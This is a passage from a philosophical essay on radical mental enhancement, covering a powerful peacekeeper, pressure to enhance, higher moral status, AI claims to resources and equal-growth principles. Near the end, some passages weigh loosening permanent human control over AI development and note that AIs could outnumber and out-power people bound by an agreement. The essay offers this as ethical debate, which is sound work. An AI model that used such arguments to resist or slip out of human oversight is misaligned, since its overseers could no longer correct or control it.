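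It may be hard to police what people do without policing how large their minds become. Cameras can catch a poisoner today because she has to mix chemicals or type instructions. Someone who could design a plague entirely in her head would give no warning until she acted. The peacekeeper could read everyone's thoughts, which would severely violate their privacy, or it could watch the laboratories and factories that people need to carry out their plans. This second option would be much less intrusive, but the peacekeeper would have to react very quickly.

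The peacekeeper would also have to stay stronger than the people it policed. If it never grew, it would eventually have to stop anyone who was about to surpass it, which would put a ceiling on growth. If it grew along with them, it would use power that they could have used. If it needed as much power as everyone else combined, it would take half the total, and each person would lose one doubling. That seems a small sacrifice for safety, though people would still be unable to overthrow a peacekeeper that turned against them.

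In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns that oppressive control can make more people want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade. Some people would plausibly react this way, though a novel isn't evidence of how common such reactions are. A harsh peacekeeper might therefore create the enemies it was meant to stop, and in Open growth those enemies could also grow.

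Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, much as a mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. With such a map, a peacekeeper could forbid a few specific powers and leave the rest alone. Nobody has made one yet, and the hardest technologies to map would be those invented by minds much larger than ours.

### Pressure on people who don't want to grow

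A peacekeeper would not protect people from law-abiding competitors. Yudkowsky noted, when discussing limits on how fast people may grow, that if others can grow as fast as they like, you may have to grow faster than you prefer to keep up.

Suppose two architects compete for the same work, and each likes her mind as it is. If only one enlarges her mind, she wins every contract. If both do, they share the work as before, but with minds that neither wanted. So each has a reason to enlarge her mind whatever the other does. They might both support banning enhancement, but a ban would also stop a third architect who wanted a larger mind for its own sake.

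A pace limit would ease the pressure, but another of Yudkowsky's readers feared that if everyone could grow at the rate that suited them, people would alter themselves to suit faster rates, in "a sort of race to the bottom". The reader also expected something like a caste system, in which those who started ahead and improved fastest would always overshadow the rest. Raising everyone to the same ever-increasing standard would prevent this, but it would force the beekeeper to grow, and the reader thought it would make standing out almost impossible. The reader preferred to create many new people who cared little about status, so that the original humans could feel special among them, but this would mean designing some people's desires for the benefit of others.

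It might be better to make falling behind less harmful. If everyone had a secure home and income, an architect who lost a contract would still have both. In a world of huge minds, this could take only a small share of resources, since human lives need so little by comparison. But money wouldn't restore her influence. She might still have a vote but be unable to follow the debate.

### Would greater minds matter more?

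A secure income would also be little comfort if greater minds came to matter more morally. Most people think a person matters more than a sheep. If that is because people have greater mental powers, someone with far greater powers than ours might matter more than we do.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give someone a higher moral status than other people. According to Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be accountable to them has the same moral status. Reasoning better than others doesn't make someone count for more, so an enhanced person would have the same status as any other person.

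Agar replies that there may be more than one threshold. A language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but it also has an advanced class. Similarly, differences within the human range might not affect moral status, although much larger ones would.

Buchanan also thinks people are inviolable, which roughly means that nobody may sacrifice them for others' benefit. It is hard to see what protection could be higher than that. Agar reports Jeff McMahan's answer that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it could be right to kill an innocent person to save a large enough number of others. It might be wrong to kill a being of higher status even to save that many ordinary people.

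Agar admits that we can't say what would give someone this status. He thinks we should expect this, because fully understanding the required kind of reasoning would mean being able to do it. But he thinks a higher status probably exists, because we already recognise three levels, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, and it would be surprising if there were none above us.

He concludes that creating beings of higher status would be wrong. We think it is wrong to kill a person in a medical experiment that would benefit other people, but we allow such experiments on monkeys. Higher beings might be entitled to use ordinary people in the same way. He thinks we should avoid this problem by not creating them, since we have no duty to do so.

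The comparison with monkeys supports Agar's argument less than he thinks. As far as we know, none of the beings we sacrifice for human benefit can reason with us about whether we should. Buchanan can say that this inability is why we may sacrifice them, and that ordinary people could still reason with their neighbours, however clever those neighbours became. The beekeeper, for example, could still ask a vast mind to justify itself and object to its answer.

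Our beliefs about lower levels of status are also inconsistent. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) notes that most people would let surgeons kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but would never let them kill a human with similar mental abilities. He thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference. Until someone does, it would be rash to add higher levels of status.

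Philosophers disagree even about whether enhancement would raise or lower moral status. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that people who hold views like Buchanan's must accept that radically enhanced people would have a higher status. *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a person's status.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of a moral status higher than ours but doesn't accept Agar's view that creating beings with that status would be wrong. Agar assumes that these beings would treat ordinary people only in morally justified ways. People often mistreat animals, so Douglas thinks the right comparison is with animals in a world where people treat them justly. It isn't clear that those animals would be worse off than if people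 had never existed.

Douglas argues that even if ordinary people ended up worse off, the good lives of the higher beings might outweigh the harm. He imagines a choice about whether to bring people into a world that contains only non-human animals. Creating people would harm the animals, yet it might not be wrong. He adds that someone who rose to a higher status would benefit, because it would become harder to justify sacrificing her.

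This last benefit would put even more pressure on people who didn't want to grow, since staying as they were would become more dangerous as others grew. A society could remove the danger by forbidding anyone to sacrifice a person for a greater mind's benefit, whether or not greater minds matter more.

### Why human growth?

AIs may also have claims to room and resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AIs whose experiences and desires matter morally. Some could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They might think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in each calendar year. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the digital minds would have a strong claim to it when energy was scarce.

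A similar argument applies to growth, because an AI might grow much further than a human on the same amount of power. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates two ways AIs could outweigh us, individually and through their numbers. One efficient AI might want a large share of the available power, while a trillion copies might each want an ordinary share.

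Some people might welcome AIs as humanity's successors, and if growth is what matters, it's fair to ask why any of it should be human. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if creating good new lives is very important, failing to create super-beneficiaries could count as an existential catastrophe. Barnett compares AIs to grown children, which also suggests letting them go their own way.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, argue for coexistence instead of succession. They think an AI might become a subject, with a continuing identity and norms of its own, and that people should then negotiate with it instead of controlling it. They propose raising AIs as good parents raise children, starting with strong guidance and gradually giving them more say. They argue mostly by analogy that this would make AIs cooperative,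 and they accept that the claim needs testing. But if an AI did become a subject, permanent human control over its development would limit its growth much as Care limits ours.

People could defend putting human growth first by appealing to partiality. Parents may pay for their own daughter's education before a stranger's without thinking that she matters more. Shulman and Bostrom consider this kind of argument but warn that people have used similar ones to justify oppressing other races. If closeness is what matters, someone might also owe more to an AI she has worked with for thirty years than to a human stranger. And parents who favour their daughter still have no right to keep other children out of school.

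Prior existence provides a different reason. On some views, we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. Leaving an AI unbuilt wrongs nobody, so people may decline to create rivals for scarce energy. This is a good reason to be careful about creating such minds, but it no longer helps once they exist. In its strict form, it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who aren't yet born. The argument would be more useful if growth let people live for 5,000 years, because many of those who needed the energy then would be people who already exist.

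The growth criterion fits best with equal claims for humans and AIs. If human growth matters because people can direct their own development, an AI's growth should matter too if it can do the same. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two related principles. If two beings function in the same way and have the same experiences, their moral status should not depend on what they are made of or how they came to exist. Under equal claims, humans would keep their claim to grow but would have to share the available resources with AIs.

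Beings can have equal claims without having a right to copy themselves without limit. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would restrict births if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote. Rules we would accept for ourselves in those situations could also be fair to AIs.

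Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This would be almost ideal for someone who cared only about total welfare. They think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. It would be fairly good for human growth too, since with a ten-thousandth of the resources, each person would have only about 13 fewer doublings (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3).

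Keeping this agreement would be harder than making it, because the AIs would outnumber the people relying on it and be more capable than them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most AIs to want to preserve it. They admit that this might wrong the AIs, but point out that AIs have no natural desires, so their designers have to choose some. That is a reasonable defence of giving an AI initial goals, but a weaker defence of making it unable ever to outgrow them.

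### Equal growth for all

Rawls's principle of equal liberty suggests a parallel principle for growth, that each person may grow as far as is compatible with similar growth for everyone. This would rule out the limit in Care, since a cellist who gets slightly better leaves everyone else as free to improve as before. It would also forbid taking all the available resources before others could use them. But it would allow a limit on the pace of growth if the first people to grow could otherwise shut out the rest.

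Suppose the mathematician and the beekeeper share a power supply of 1,024 units, and a mind of today's size uses one unit. The mathematician wants to grow as far as she can, while the beekeeper wants to stay as she is. If they divide the power equally, each gets 512 units. The mathematician can double the size of her mind nine times, and the beekeeper leaves 511 units unused.

The mathematician might ask to borrow the beekeeper's spare power. With 1,023 units, she could double her mind almost ten times, so the beekeeper's spare power is worth about one doubling to her. But if the beekeeper later decided to grow, the mathematician would have to give up half her mind, perhaps including memories and skills she had come to depend on. If the mathematician could refuse, the beekeeper would no longer have the same opportunity to grow. The principle doesn't settle whether the mathematician may borrow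 the power, or how much notice she should get before returning it. Someone would also have to stop her from using her much larger mind to persuade the beekeeper to give up her share.

It's also unclear what "like growth" means. Suppose an AI joins them that needs only a quarter as much power as a human for a mind of the same size. If each of the three gets an equal share, about 341 units, the AI can become four times as large as the mathematician. For all three to reach the same size, the AI would need about 114 units and each human about 455. Both divisions treat them equally in some sense.

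Size may not be the right measure. The beekeeper might spend ten years learning to forgive her brother, which would develop her emotionally but use almost no extra resources. The mathematician could say that her kind of growth takes more resources, so she needs a larger share to have the same opportunity. The beekeeper could answer that having tastes that require more doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share.

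The principle also leaves open who counts as a separate claimant. If the AI made 1,021 copies of itself and each had an equal claim, every share would fall to one unit. The beekeeper could carry on as before, and each copy could still double its mind twice, but the mathematician couldn't grow at all. Treating the copies as a single claimant would protect her. But after a century of living separately, each copy could reasonably object that it had become a separate individual.
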